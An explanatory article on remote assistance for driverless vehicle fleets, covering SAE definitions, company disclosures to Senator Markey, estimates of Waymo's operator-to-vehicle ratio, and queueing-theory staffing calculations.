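# Remote operators for driverless vehicle fleets: staffing ratios, escalation and loss of connection

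## What do remote operators do for a driverless vehicle?

A remote operator is a person who supports a driverless vehicle from a distance, usually from a desk in an operations centre. In driverless taxis, shuttles and trucks, onboard sensors and software monitor the road, steer and brake. The software cannot handle some situations alone, such as an unannounced lane closure, so companies keep operators on duty who can look through the vehicle's cameras and send help. Waymo calls these workers "Remote Assistance agents", Zoox calls them "TeleGuidance tacticians", and Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, calls them "remote assistance specialists".

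Remote operators' work has grown with the fleets. In December 2026, The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis* reported that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had 4,000 vehicles in 15 US cities. Tesla had 42 autonomous vehicles registered in Texas in May 2026 and more than 1,500 in November, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026), though a registered vehicle may not be carrying passengers.

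Much of the public record on the job comes from one exchange of letters. On February 3, 2026, Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts, asked autonomous vehicle companies how their remote staff work, and seven replied in February and March. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) is Aurora's reply, and the others came from Waymo, Tesla, Zoox, Motional, Nuro and May Mobility. In these letters the companies describe their own operations. The only outside audit of remote assistance they mention is a 2025 audit of Waymo's programme by TÜV SÜD, a certification firm. Waymo says the audit found its practice in line with industry guidance.

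### The basic terms

The common vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard better known as J3016. An automated driving system, or ADS, is the hardware and software that can perform the whole dynamic driving task for a sustained period. The dynamic driving task is the moment-to-moment work of driving: steering, speeding up and slowing down, watching the road, responding to what appears on it, planning manoeuvres and signalling to others. It excludes choosing the destination and the timing of the trip, so under J3016 someone in an office who sends a taxi to a different address is not driving it.

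Driverless fleets of this kind run at Level 4, as defined in J3016. A Level 4 system drives only under the conditions its makers designed it for, such as inside one city centre, and must be able to handle its own failures without a human. When a trip cannot or should not continue, the ADS performs a minimal risk manoeuvre to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, which the standard defines as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. J3016 allows the vehicle to leave the traffic lanes, return to its depot or stop in its path, depending on what has failed and where, so a vehicle in a minimal risk condition can still be blocking a street.

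Latency is the time a message takes to travel between vehicle and operator. The time a vehicle waits for help also includes finding a free operator and letting that person look, think and reply. Waymo told Markey in a letter that the median one-way latency to its US centres was about 150 milliseconds and the average wait for an answer was "a matter of seconds". Most of the delay in an ordinary request therefore comes from the human rather than the network.

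### One request from start to finish

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes a case in which a driverless taxi comes to roadworks with cones in an odd pattern. The ADS can detect the cones but cannot determine which lane they close.

The vehicle itself requests help, under conditions that the industry's Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium calls "triggers" in its best-practice guide (AVSC, 2023). Each company sets its own threshold for these requests. J3016 ties remote assistance to a situation the ADS "cannot manage", but Waymo says its vehicles also ask when more context might help, even if the ADS could confidently go ahead without it. A vehicle with a lower threshold will ask more often on the same roads, which is one reason to compare request rates with care. May Mobility gave the lack of standard measures as a reason for not publishing its own rates.

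Vehicles also differ in what they do while they wait. Motional wrote in its letter that its car comes to a safe stop before asking for help, and that most exchanges happen at a standstill or at very low speed. Waymo's ADS keeps working on the problem using its sensor data, and the obstruction may move or a gap may open in the meantime. Waymo told Markey that the ADS resolves the "vast majority" of its requests by itself before an agent answers, but gave no figure and treats its request rates as confidential.

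Software assigns each vehicle's request for help to an operator. Waymo matches the request with a free agent from its "work assignment pool" who holds the certificate for that type of question. Tesla's operators work from a help queue and connect to a vehicle only when internal software assigns it to them. An operator assigned this way hasn't seen the last few minutes of the drive, so the tools have to supply that context. Waymo's agents see live feeds from the exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the car perceives around it, and they can rewind the feeds. Motional's cars send a proposed plan along with the context.

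When cones block a lane, the remote agent may only need to confirm which lane is shut. Waymo's agents can also ask the vehicle to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, propose a path for it. A Motional agent approves the car's plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to get round a blocked pick-up area. Waymo's agents also check whether a cabin is empty or clean.

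Before the vehicle moves, the ADS checks the operator's answer against current sensor data, because the scene may have changed since the operator looked. Waymo cites a recorded case in which its vehicle held back from a suggested route when a cyclist was about to enter it. Once the road had cleared, the vehicle backed up to make space, the operator suggested a way back into the road, and the vehicle took it. The ADS can also reject a suggestion outright. Either way, the operator returns to the pool and takes the next request, probably from a different vehicle.

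This check catches only some errors. An ADS can detect a cyclist in a proposed path, but it is much less able to correct a wrong answer about the colour of a traffic light if it requested help because it could not identify the colour. For this reason, the safety engineer Phil Koopman insists in *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?* that remote assistants have a role in safety.

### Answering, watching and driving

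The roadworks case is an example of remote assistance, which J3016 calls "event-driven". An event prompts the ADS to request help, and a person responds with information or advice. The ADS performs the entire dynamic driving task throughout.

Continuous monitoring differs from answering a vehicle's requests because the person has to notice the problem. Koopman makes this distinction in *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*. His "supervisor" watches and steps in even when the vehicle has not asked, while his "decider" waits for the vehicle's question. J3016 similarly notes that someone who hears a fire alarm and reacts was not necessarily monitoring it.

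In remote driving, a person performs some or all of the dynamic driving task in real time over a network, with the authority to overrule the ADS on steering and speed. Many people call this teleoperation, a word J3016 avoids because writers use it in different senses. Frameworks also differ on where monitoring ends and remote driving begins. The British standards body BSI (2023) counts watching the road "with a view to immediate and safety-critical intervention" as remote driving, so a person who watches a vehicle and has an emergency stop button is a remote driver even before pressing it. *Automated Driving Roles*, a glossary that compares national rules and standards, notes these differences and treats the remote monitor and the remote driver as separate roles.

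The number of vehicles one operator can cover depends largely on the operator's task. The usual measure is vehicles per operator, which is the number of vehicles in service divided by the number of operators on duty at the same time. An operator who drives remotely can handle only one vehicle at a time. An operator who monitors can watch several, but each added vehicle takes attention from the rest even when nothing is happening. An operator who answers requests spends no time on vehicles that don't send any, so the limit depends on how often vehicles send requests and how long each one takes to answer.

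In *NAVI*, a student research poster from Iowa State University, Chen, Korver and Phillips (2025) expect continuous monitoring of many vehicles to become infeasible as robotaxi numbers rise. They propose queues of requests instead, which they say let fleets and staff "scale arbitrarily". This is a premise of their project that they had not tested, and a queue needs more people when many requests arrive at once. Still, the staffing Waymo reports in *Advice, not control* (2026) fits the general picture, since about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 vehicles would be far too few to watch every car.

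The kind of help vehicles request also changes as their software changes. Motional reported that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by March 2026. Because these figures are shares of all interactions, they don't show whether the cars need less help overall.

Remote roles differ just as much in how heavily they depend on the connection. A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres a second. At a one-way latency of 250 milliseconds, the median Waymo gives for its centres abroad, a remote driver would see the road as it looked when the car was 3.5 metres further back, and the steering command would take more time to reach the car. In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman lists latency and the difficulty of understanding the scene from afar among the significant problems of remote driving. A monitor who has to intervene within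 moments cannot do so when the link drops, so the vehicle must either stop or continue without that protection.

With remote assistance, a late answer mostly just delays the vehicle, provided the ADS can stay safe while it waits. Zoox argued similarly to Markey that even if an operator's picture is out of date, the vehicle would not act on guidance that conflicts with its real surroundings. This argument depends heavily on the ADS staying safe while it waits, and the letters include no test results to support that claim.

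A weakness of remote assistance is that the ADS has to recognise when it needs help. If the system makes a mistake without detecting any uncertainty, it sends no request, and under a purely event-driven arrangement no one is watching to catch it. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) pointed to the limits of remote supervision when a vehicle, or the public, needs urgent intervention.

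### Where the companies place themselves

The table follows the companies' own accounts in the letters to Markey.

| Company | What brings a person in | What the person can do | Can a person drive remotely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | A request from the ADS | Answer questions, suggest lanes or paths | No, by its account |
| Zoox | A request from the ADS; staff also "monitor" the fleet | Assess the scene, suggest a path | No |
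| Tesla | A request from the ADS or a rider | Advise, change the path, send set commands such as a reboot | Yes, briefly and as a last resort |
| Motional | A request from the stopped or slow-moving car | Approve the car's plan or suggest another | No |
| Aurora | A trigger from the truck | Give information or advice | No |
| Nuro | Uncertainty or an unusual situation | Give limited, structured input | No |
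| May Mobility | Not clearly stated | Suggest or approve driving choices | No |

Waymo says its agents do not continuously watch a vehicle or a group of vehicles. It rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers because dispatchers follow a flight for its whole duration. The company also says it has never used remote driving. It has built a tool for prompting a stopped car to move slowly onto the shoulder of a fast road, but has so far used it only in training.

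Zoox, which Amazon owns, is harder to classify. The company writes in its letter that staff monitor its robotaxis but are not "in the loop" until the ADS sends a request. It does not specify whether monitoring means, for example, watching video from moving cars or checking a map with status lights. Because the ADS has to request help, the arrangement looks closer to Waymo's than to supervision in Koopman's sense, but staff who monitor the fleet might notice a stranded car sooner than agents who wait for questions.

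Tesla's operators mostly provide remote assistance, but in rare cases they can do remote driving. The company permits temporary direct control at very low speed once other options have run out. The operator then handles one vehicle and needs a good connection, which Tesla's system checks before it accepts commands.

The smaller companies' wording is unclear in places. Nuro refers to remote assistants who "supervise" vehicles, but the rest of its letter describes help on request. May Mobility refers to the rate at which its team "initiates sessions", so it is unclear whether the vehicle or the person acts first. Motional wrote its letter before it began driverless service for Uber customers in Las Vegas. Those cars had a human behind the wheel until December 2026.

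### How staffing, escalation and fallback depend on each other

In one question, Markey asked each company for its policies on operator-to-vehicle ratios, escalation and loss of connection. Waymo and May Mobility declined to answer, citing confidential business information. Tesla skipped the question, and Aurora listed topics its policies cover but did not give their content.

Staffing ratios, escalation and fallback all affect what happens when a driverless vehicle needs help. The ratio of vehicles to operators affects how long a taxi stopped at traffic cones waits before anyone looks at the problem. If the first answer does not work, escalation passes the problem to someone with more authority, more skill or physical access to the vehicle. Fallback is what the vehicle does when no answer comes. For example, an Aurora truck whose request goes unanswered should make a safe manoeuvre by itself,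 such as pulling off the freeway.

A problem in one of these areas tends to cause problems in the others. Waymo instructs its operators to escalate when latency becomes significant, so a poor network can create extra work for senior staff. A car that has stopped safely may need a person to get it moving again, and that person may come from the same group of staff who were too busy to answer earlier. Zoox tracks utilisation, the share of on-duty time that its operators spend on requests, and can respond by bringing in more staff, moving sessions to another centre or taking robotaxis out of service.

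## How many vehicles does one remote operator cover?

The most useful published figures come from Waymo, which announced on February 17, 2026 that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. The company had kept such figures confidential until that week, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology*.

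According to Elektroniktidningen's *40 robotaxi per operatör på Weride* (2026), the newsletter The AV Market Strategist calculated the figure of about 43 vehicles per agent by dividing 3,000 vehicles by 70 agents. The figure has since circulated as Waymo's ratio, although Waymo did not publish it.

The figure of 43 is a poor guide to workload because it counts the whole fleet. At any moment many of the cars are charging, parked or at a depot for cleaning, and a parked car rarely needs an operator. A proper count of vehicles per operator would include only the vehicles in service. Herger (2026) notes in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* that Waymo does not disclose that number.

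### How many cars are moving at once

Waymo's published mileage allows a rough estimate of how many of its cars are moving at once. Together they drive more than 4 million miles a week, or about 23,800 miles every hour. If they average 25 mph while driving, about 950 are moving at a typical moment. If they average 15 mph, the number is about 1,590.

| Assumed average speed | Cars moving at a typical moment | Share of the 3,000 | Moving cars per agent |
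|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | about 950 | 32% | 14 |
| 20 mph | about 1,190 | 40% | 17 |
| 15 mph | about 1,590 | 53% | 23 |

The average speed has to include time at red lights and in traffic, so the lower speeds suit dense city streets and the higher ones trips with a lot of freeway. Even at 15 mph, an agent covers only about half as many moving cars as the figure of 43 implies.

In an average hour, Waymo's cars drive about 340 miles and complete about 34 paid trips for each agent on duty. These figures come from the same data but do not depend on an assumed speed.

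These estimates leave out cars that are in service but standing still, such as a taxi waiting at the kerb for its passenger. If pick-up and drop-off together took five minutes per trip, 400,000 trips a week would add about 200 cars at any moment, or roughly three per agent.

A stationary car can also take up more of an operator's time than a moving one. The Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (2026) describes a passenger who fell asleep on a six-minute Waymo ride. A remote assistant tried repeatedly to wake him through the car's speakers, then called 911. Firefighters opened the door nearly an hour after the trip ended. Austin recorded 99 calls about sleeping passengers in Waymo's first nine months there, or two to three a week. Such cases are rare, but an estimate based on miles doesn't include them.

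A weekly average also doesn't show the ratio at busy hours. Waymo told Markey that it tracks requests by city and time of day so that it has enough staff, which suggests that the number of agents on duty varies around 70. If that number rises with the number of moving cars, the ratio may stay fairly steady through the day. But if it stays close to 70, an agent could be covering well over 23 moving cars on a busy evening, and up to 43 if the entire fleet were on the road.

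Finally, the 70 includes the Event Response Team, senior staff who deal with collisions, talk to police and arrange towing. They are not available for routine questions while doing this work. Waymo has not said how many of the 70 belong to this team. According to its letter to Markey, about half of its agents are in the United States, including the whole team. If the staff on duty divide the same way, the team makes up at most about 35 of the 70. With 35 on the team, the other 35 agents would each cover between 27 and 45 moving cars.

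### Staff on duty and staff employed

Waymo has 70 remote assistance agents on duty at a time, which some coverage has mistaken for its entire remote assistance staff. Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare*, for example, reported in September 2026 that Waymo employs 70 agents. Staffing one desk around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Seventy desks therefore need nearly 300 people, before any allowance for holidays and illness. With that many employed, Waymo would have about 10 vehicles per operator on staff.

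Aurora's rota leads to a similar multiple. Interiano wrote that its specialists work 12-hour day or night shifts and rotate between four days on and three days on. That averages 42 hours a week, so each round-the-clock position needs four employees. Comparing the number of employees at one company with the number on shift at another could therefore give a result that is wrong by a factor of four.

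Breaks reduce coverage further. May Mobility's operators actively work for 6 hours and 55 minutes of the main shift, which runs from 9:45 am to 6 pm. Waymo's software removes agents from the assignment pool when they log out for a break, but the company doesn't make clear whether its count of 70 agents includes those on break.

The fleet and staff counts also need to be from the same date, as the two February figures are. Jalopnik put Waymo's fleet at more than 3,800 vehicles in September. Dividing that by 70 would give 54 vehicles per agent, but it would combine a new fleet count with an old staff count. Waymo told Markey that requests per mile had fallen and that it would adjust its staffing as they continued to fall. The staff may therefore have grown more slowly than the fleet, but the later fleet count doesn't show by how much.

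### Figures from other fleets

Tony Han, chief executive of the Chinese robotaxi company WeRide, said on a March 23, 2026 earnings call that the company had gone from 10 vehicles per remote assistant in 2024 to 40, MarketBeat reported (WeRide, 2026). He described the remaining labour cost as "marginal". KrASIA's *WeRide revenue surges on robotaxi growth but losses remain high* reported the change alongside a 38% fall in WeRide's cost of owning and running its vehicles in China, which also reflected cheaper parts.

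Simple arithmetic supports Han's point about cost. If an operator cost $30 an hour, an illustrative figure, the cost per vehicle would be $3 an hour at 10 vehicles per operator and 75 cents at 40. Doubling the ratio to 80 would save only about 37 cents more. Each further doubling would save half as much as the last, while still doubling the number of vehicles each operator has to cover.

WeRide's human-to-vehicle ratio of 1:40 is harder to interpret because it could be based on staff employed, staff on duty or vehicles on one person's screen. Han gave the ratio while discussing costs in China, so it probably describes the Chinese fleet. Elektroniktidningen reported one operator for every three WeRide cars in Saudi Arabia.

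A small group of closely supervised cars can greatly lower a company's average number of cars per operator. Suppose a company runs 1,000 cars at 40 per operator and another 100 at three per operator. It needs about 58 operators, an average of about 19 cars each. The company could truthfully quote 40, 19 or 3, depending on which cars it included.

Pony.ai, another Chinese company, reportedly has 20 vehicles per remote operator. The AV Market Strategist, a newsletter quoted by Human Progress, traced this figure to the company's earnings call for the first quarter of 2025, when Pony.ai was aiming for 30 by the end of that year. Elektroniktidningen still gave 20 in March 2026, so either Pony.ai missed its target or the older figure was still being repeated. The newsletter adds that Chinese regulators long required about one operator for every three vehicles, so a low ratio in China may reflect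 a legal minimum for staffing more than what the cars can do.

These companies have a reason to present the ratio favourably, because investors see it as a sign of technical progress and lower costs. No outside body has a standard way of calculating it. According to Longport, Wang Haojun of Pony.ai named the ratio and the scale of operations as the two keys to running a large driverless service.

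Baidu's Apollo Go is one of the few services close to Waymo in weekly trips. City News Service's *China's Robotaxi 'Profit Milestone' Depends on How You Calculate It*, which uses Apollo Go as its main example, reported in August 2026 that Chinese robotaxis had replaced in-car safety staff with remote monitoring, but gave no number of operators. If remote monitoring means watching cars continuously, a ratio for Apollo Go would describe a different job from the one Waymo's remote operators do.

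Staffing for driverless trucks is just as hard to compare. Aurora named its two remote assistance sites, in Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh, and described its shifts, but did not say how many specialists or trucks were on duty. Its trucks carry no passengers, so its specialists don't have to wake sleeping riders. A truck operator might therefore cover more vehicles than a taxi operator, even with equally good driving software.

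| Fleet | Reported vehicles per operator | What the figure counts | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, whole fleet | 43 (February 2026) | All vehicles per agent on duty | Division of Waymo's own totals |
| Waymo, moving cars | 14 to 23 (February 2026) | Estimated moving vehicles per agent on duty | Waymo's mileage and an assumed speed |
| WeRide, probably China | 40 (2025) | Unclear whether staff employed or on duty | Han's statement to investors, in MarketBeat |
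| WeRide, Saudi Arabia | 3 (March 2026) | Unclear whether staff employed or on duty | Elektroniktidningen |
| Pony.ai | 20 (early 2025) | Unclear whether staff employed or on duty | Newsletter quoted by Human Progress |
| Aurora trucks | Not disclosed | Sites and shift pattern only | Interiano |

Only the Waymo rows are based on a count of staff on duty. None of the figures is a tested limit on how many vehicles one person can safely watch at once.

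### Why a ratio needs a request rate

The AV Market Strategist argued that if 70 agents can cover 3,000 vehicles, the cars must handle the vast majority of situations by themselves. The ratio rules out the suspicion that people are secretly driving robotaxis. With 14 to 23 moving cars per agent, each car could get at most about two and a half to four and a half minutes of human attention per hour of driving.

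The ratio is much weaker evidence about how often the cars need help. If an average request takes 30 seconds to answer, an agent working without a pause could answer 120 in an hour. Waymo's cars cover about 340 miles per agent in that time, so the 70 agents could in principle keep up with a request every 2.8 miles. The published figures are also consistent with one request per car every 1,000 miles, which would leave the agents idle for most of their shifts.

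Comparisons between companies have the same problem. Two fleets could each have 40 moving cars per operator and requests that take 45 seconds, but differ in how often each car asks for help. If each car in the first fleet asks once every eight hours of driving, its operators are busy for less than four minutes an hour. If each car in the second asks once an hour, its operators are busy half the time. The second fleet would have far less spare capacity on an unusually busy evening, and more of its cars would have to wait when several asked at once, which the ratio doesn't show.

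A company can raise its ratio of vehicles to operators without improving its cars, by putting fewer operators on each shift and letting vehicles wait longer for help. Telling this apart from real progress requires some measure of waiting time.

Request rates need careful definition as well. Waymo says its cars settle most requests themselves, so they could send many times as many requests as agents answer. The rate also changes with conditions. During a power cut, for example, Waymo's cars may ask for confirmation before crossing a junction where the traffic lights are out.

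An older case shows how widely two counts from one company can differ. A letter to Waymo from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) cited a 2021 Reuters report in which an anonymous former Waymo operator said he had to intervene about 30 times a day. Waymo had publicly reported 21 disengagements, in which the automated driving stops and a person takes over, in more than 600,000 miles of driving in 2020. According to the letter, the reason for the gap is unclear. The operator may have been counting every time he helped a car, while the official total covered a much narrower set of events. Outsiders cannot check this because there is no agreed definition of what to count.

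### What the companies withheld

In question 1(c) of his letters, Markey asked how often remote sessions occur, per mile or per trip, and what share of them changes the vehicle's driving plan. In question 4, he requested the companies' policies on staffing ratios, escalation and lost connections. His office also sent the companies follow-up questions.

All seven companies declined to give the frequency, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on the replies. Their reasons differed:

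- **Waymo** defended keeping its ratios and request rates confidential by arguing that they would give competitors insight into its engineering progress and its plans for growth. It added that releasing the policies requested in question 4 would also create a national security risk.
- **May Mobility** also claimed confidentiality, and added that its rates change too quickly for past results to be a guide.
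- **Aurora** said only that the frequency "varies". It described its operational details as proprietary and offered a private briefing.
- **Tesla** left both questions out of its reply and referred in general terms to trade secrets.
- **Nuro** said that a detailed public answer could create security weaknesses, compromise privacy or reveal proprietary information.
- **Motional** described how the mix of requests had changed but did not give their number.
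- **Zoox** said that it tracks how busy its operators are, but gave neither a rate nor a reason for leaving it out.

Markey's office argues that companies should disclose how often their cars still depend on human guidance, because they present the technology to the public as a way to remove human error from driving. It also argues that lawmakers and regulators need the number to judge the risks. The report is most critical of Tesla because Tesla's operators can take direct control of a car at low speed, so how often they intervene matters more.

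Waymo has a weak case for keeping its basic operator-to-vehicle ratio confidential. The letter that lists such ratios as confidential also gives the approximate number of agents on duty and the size of the fleet, which is enough to estimate the ratio. WeRide presented its own ratio to investors as good news. Waymo has a stronger case for withholding finer details, such as request rates by city and hour, which a competitor could use to find where Waymo's software performs poorly.

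Waymo also argued that the raw number of requests is "not material" to understanding how well its system performs, because the cars resolve most of them on their own. That is a fair objection to measuring autonomy by the number of requests, but a weaker one to using it for staffing, since Waymo uses its own request data to decide how many agents it needs. An outsider would need the same data to judge whether 70 agents are enough.

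Publishing only a request rate could also give companies a reason to make their cars ask for help less often, if the public treated every request as a failure. A car with a low threshold for asking may be safer than one that rarely asks. Markey also asked how many sessions change the driving plan, which would help separate cautious checks from cases where the car needed a different answer. May Mobility's complaint about the lack of standard measures is reasonable, but it supports creating a common standard as much as it supports keeping the numbers private.

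Several companies did not rule out sharing the data confidentially. Waymo objected to putting it in a letter that might become public without legal protection, and Tesla offered to discuss alternatives through "appropriate channels". A regulator that can protect trade secrets could therefore ask for the same figures. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, Markey has urged the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, to investigate the industry's remote assistance practices, and says he is working on legislation.

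## How is the number of operators worked out?

A company that answers requests from its vehicles has much the same staffing problem as a call centre. It needs to know how many vehicles are active, how often each one sends a request, how long an operator spends on a request and how long a vehicle can acceptably wait. Companies keep most of these figures confidential, but the method is public and comes from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. *Beyond safety drivers* (Hampshire, Bao and colleagues, 2020) applied it to remote operators.

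### Offered load and utilisation

The calculation starts with the offered load, which is the number of requests that arrive per hour multiplied by the average handling time in hours. This is how many operators would be needed to handle the requests if operators could work without gaps.

If a fleet has 1,000 active vehicles and each sends one help request an hour, operators receive 1,000 requests an hour. At 60 seconds per request, that is 1,000 minutes of work every hour. Dividing by the 60 minutes in an hour gives an offered load of 16.7 operators. These inputs are round numbers and do not describe any company.

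Utilisation is the offered load divided by the number of operators on duty. With 20 operators it is 16.7 / 20, or 83%. Each operator then handles 50 requests an hour and has about ten minutes free, spread over short gaps between requests.

If requests arrived at even intervals and each took exactly a minute, 17 operators would be enough and no vehicle would wait. But real requests bunch up by chance. Five may arrive within the same second and none in the next ten, so a company needs spare operators to keep waits short.

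### How long vehicles wait

The Erlang C formula gives the probability that a request finds every operator busy and has to wait. It takes its name from Agner Krarup Erlang, a Danish engineer who studied telephone exchanges. In plain notation it is:

P = T / (S + T)

T = (aᶜ / c!) × c / (c − a)

S = 1 + a + a²/2! + a³/3! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)!

- **P** is the probability that a request has to wait.
- **a** is the offered load, 16.7 in the example.
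- **c** is the number of operators on duty, which must be larger than a.
- **c!** means c × (c − 1) × (c − 2) and so on down to 1.
- **S** adds up the relative likelihoods of all the situations in which at least one operator is free.
- **T** does the same for the situations in which all of them are busy.

The average wait over all requests is then P × h / (c − a), where h is the average handling time. With 20 operators, P is 0.34, so about two thirds of requests get an operator immediately. The average wait is 0.34 × 60 / 3.33, or about 6 seconds. Vehicles that have to wait spend an average of 18 seconds in the queue, and about 12 of each hour's 1,000 requests wait more than a minute. After the wait, the operator takes an average of 60 seconds to handle the request.

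| Operators on duty | Active vehicles per operator | Utilisation | Requests that wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 59 | 98% | 91% | 2 min 43 s |
| 18 | 56 | 93% | 67% | 30 s |
| 19 | 53 | 88% | 48% | 12 s |
| 20 | 50 | 83% | 34% | 6 s |
| 22 | 45 | 76% | 15% | 2 s |

Cutting the number of operators from 20 to 17 raises the number of vehicles per operator by less than a fifth, but makes the average wait about 27 times longer.

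The number of operators also depends on the target chosen. Hampshire and colleagues estimated how many operators US cities would need at peak times if a tenth of all vehicles were driverless. Their estimate for Buffalo, New York, was 13 if only one request in a thousand may find every operator busy, and 35 if the vehicles that have to wait should wait 20 seconds on average. They assumed a handling time of ten minutes, so meeting the 20-second target takes 30 operators more than the offered load, however small the city. That target is a poor guide for a small fleet, because with 35 operators almost no vehicle in Buffalo would have to wait.

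### Why large fleets need fewer operators per vehicle

A fleet of 100 vehicles with the same request rate and handling time has an offered load of 1.67. Two operators could keep up with the requests, but vehicles would wait much longer than in the fleet of 1,000. With three operators, the average wait would be about 13 seconds. Four would bring it below 6 seconds, with 25 vehicles per operator, half as many as in the larger fleet.

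| Active vehicles | Operators needed for an average wait of about 6 seconds or less | Vehicles per operator | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 8% |
| 100 | 4 | 25 | 42% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 50 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 173 | 58 | 96% |

Small fleets need proportionally far more spare staff than large ones because they pool fewer requests. The number of requests in progress varies around its average by roughly the square root of that average. If the average is 1.67, the typical swing is 1.3, or 77% of the average. If the average is 167, the typical swing is 13, or 8%.

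The gain from pooling is also limited. An operator who takes a minute per request can answer at most 60 an hour, so no fleet in this example can exceed 60 vehicles per operator. Most of the gain comes by 1,000 vehicles. Expanding from 1,000 to 10,000 vehicles without changing the software or tools would improve the ratio by only about 16%.

These gains are possible only if any operator can take any vehicle's request. A company that gives each city its own team has several small queues instead of one large one. Ten separate fleets of 100 vehicles would need 40 operators in total, twice as many as one shared pool.

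### How much the inputs matter

Published estimates differ widely because they are based on very different request rates. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cites an estimate by Goodall that 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could support all driving in the United States. Americans' vehicles are in operation for 101 billion hours a year. Goodall assumed one request per 397 hours of driving, a rate taken from Waymo's 2018 disengagements in California, and five minutes of help per request.

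On those figures, the average offered load for the whole country is about 2,400 operators. The total is about eight times larger, presumably because it also covers shift rotation, busy hours and spare capacity.

For 1,000 active vehicles, Goodall's inputs give about 2.5 requests an hour and an offered load of 0.21. Two operators, each covering 500 vehicles, could then keep the average wait to about 3 seconds. The illustrative fleet above has the same number of vehicles but needs ten times as many operators.

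Disengagements are a poor measure of how often operators receive requests, because a driverless car may send a brief request while its automation stays on. There could be many more requests than disengagements.

Hampshire and colleagues used the lowest rate any company had reported in California, one disengagement per 11,000 miles, and concluded that one remote driver could replace about 14,840 human drivers. This figure is much larger than a ratio of active vehicles to operators would be, because the average American in their data drives 13,476 miles a year, or about 37 miles a day, and most of those drivers' cars are parked at any given moment. The researchers call their staffing estimates a lower bound because a company might assign several people to the same problem to get a more reliable answer. Assigning two operators to each request would double the offered load.

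Remote driving gives a very different result. Its handling time is measured in hours rather than seconds. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) modelled remotely driven trucks. In one comparison, 125 remote drivers did the work of 250 drivers in the cabs, or two trucks per person. Fewer remote drivers were needed when the service ran for more hours of the day.

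### Requests that arrive together

The Erlang C formula assumes that each request arrives independently of the others. Hampshire and colleagues explain why this assumption often fails on real roads. If a fallen tree blocks a street, the first vehicle to reach it sends a request for help, and the vehicles close behind soon send requests for the same reason.

To allow for clustered requests, they recalculated their staffing with a "peakedness" factor, the variance of the workload divided by its average. Independent requests have a peakedness of 1. At a peakedness of 4, the estimate for Los Angeles rose 22%, from 82 operators to 100, and the estimate for Buffalo rose 50%, from 12 to 18. A small operation needs a larger percentage increase in staff because it has fewer people to absorb each cluster.

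*How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) looked at larger clusters of requests. It modelled a driverless taxi fleet using New York taxi mileage and disengagement data from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. Requests arrived in batches of relative size 100, 250 or 500. Even with the largest batches, a fleet of 1,000 taxis needed at most one operator per vehicle. This is only modestly reassuring, because that ratio would eliminate all the savings from remote assistance.

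The chance that many vehicles will need help at once depends on the cause of the problem. A strange object on one street affects a handful of cars, but a power cut, a flood or a faulty software update could affect much of a fleet in the same few minutes. A staffing model based on ordinary days will not include such events.

### Requests that lapse

The basic formula assumes that every request stays in the queue until someone deals with it. But Waymo says its vehicles resolve most of their requests themselves before an agent answers.

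Suppose that 800 of the illustrative fleet's 1,000 hourly requests lapse before reaching an operator. The remaining 200 produce an offered load of 3.3, and six operators, or one per 167 vehicles, could keep the average wait below 6 seconds. But if an operator spent 20 seconds looking at each of the 800 requests before the vehicle moved on, the load would be 7.8. Staffing therefore depends on how many requests lapse and when they do, and Waymo has disclosed neither.

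Lapsed requests also limit the queue during an ordinary busy spell, because a longer wait gives vehicles more time to resolve the problem without an operator. This helps least when the cause persists. A delivery van blocking a lane may drive off within a minute, but traffic lights that lose power stay out until it returns.

### Operators who can take only some requests

Waymo's agents can take only the types of request they are certified for, which divides the pool. If a tenth of the illustrative fleet's requests had to go to specialists who did nothing else, the company would need four specialists and 19 general operators to keep both waits below 6 seconds, or 23 people instead of 20. Letting specialists answer routine requests when they are free would offset some of that increase.

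Complex cases also last longer. If ten vehicles an hour each needed 20 minutes of help, for example after a collision or with an unresponsive passenger, they would add enough work to occupy 3.3 operators. In the illustrative fleet, this would use up all the spare capacity of the 20 operators, even though these cases make up only 1% of requests. A company that plans from its typical handling time will have too few people, because rare long cases raise the average above the typical time.

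### When requests triple

Suppose a citywide event causes each of the 1,000 vehicles to need help three times an hour. Operators then receive 3,000 requests an hour, but 20 operators can answer only 1,200. The backlog initially grows by 1,800 an hour, or 30 vehicles a minute. Erlang C no longer applies because it requires that operators can keep up on average.

The backlog does not grow at that pace for long, because a vehicle already waiting for an answer usually won't send another request. If each vehicle has one open request at a time, the queue levels off at about 600 vehicles. The other 400 then send 1,200 requests an hour, the most the operators can answer, and each vehicle waits about half an hour. Even if the request rate then returned to normal immediately, the operators would need more than an hour to clear the backlog. A power cut in San Francisco caused a real surge in requests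 to Waymo.

A company can prepare for this by limiting the load before the queue forms. Zoox told Markey that it can take robotaxis out of service, bring in more operators or move sessions to another centre.

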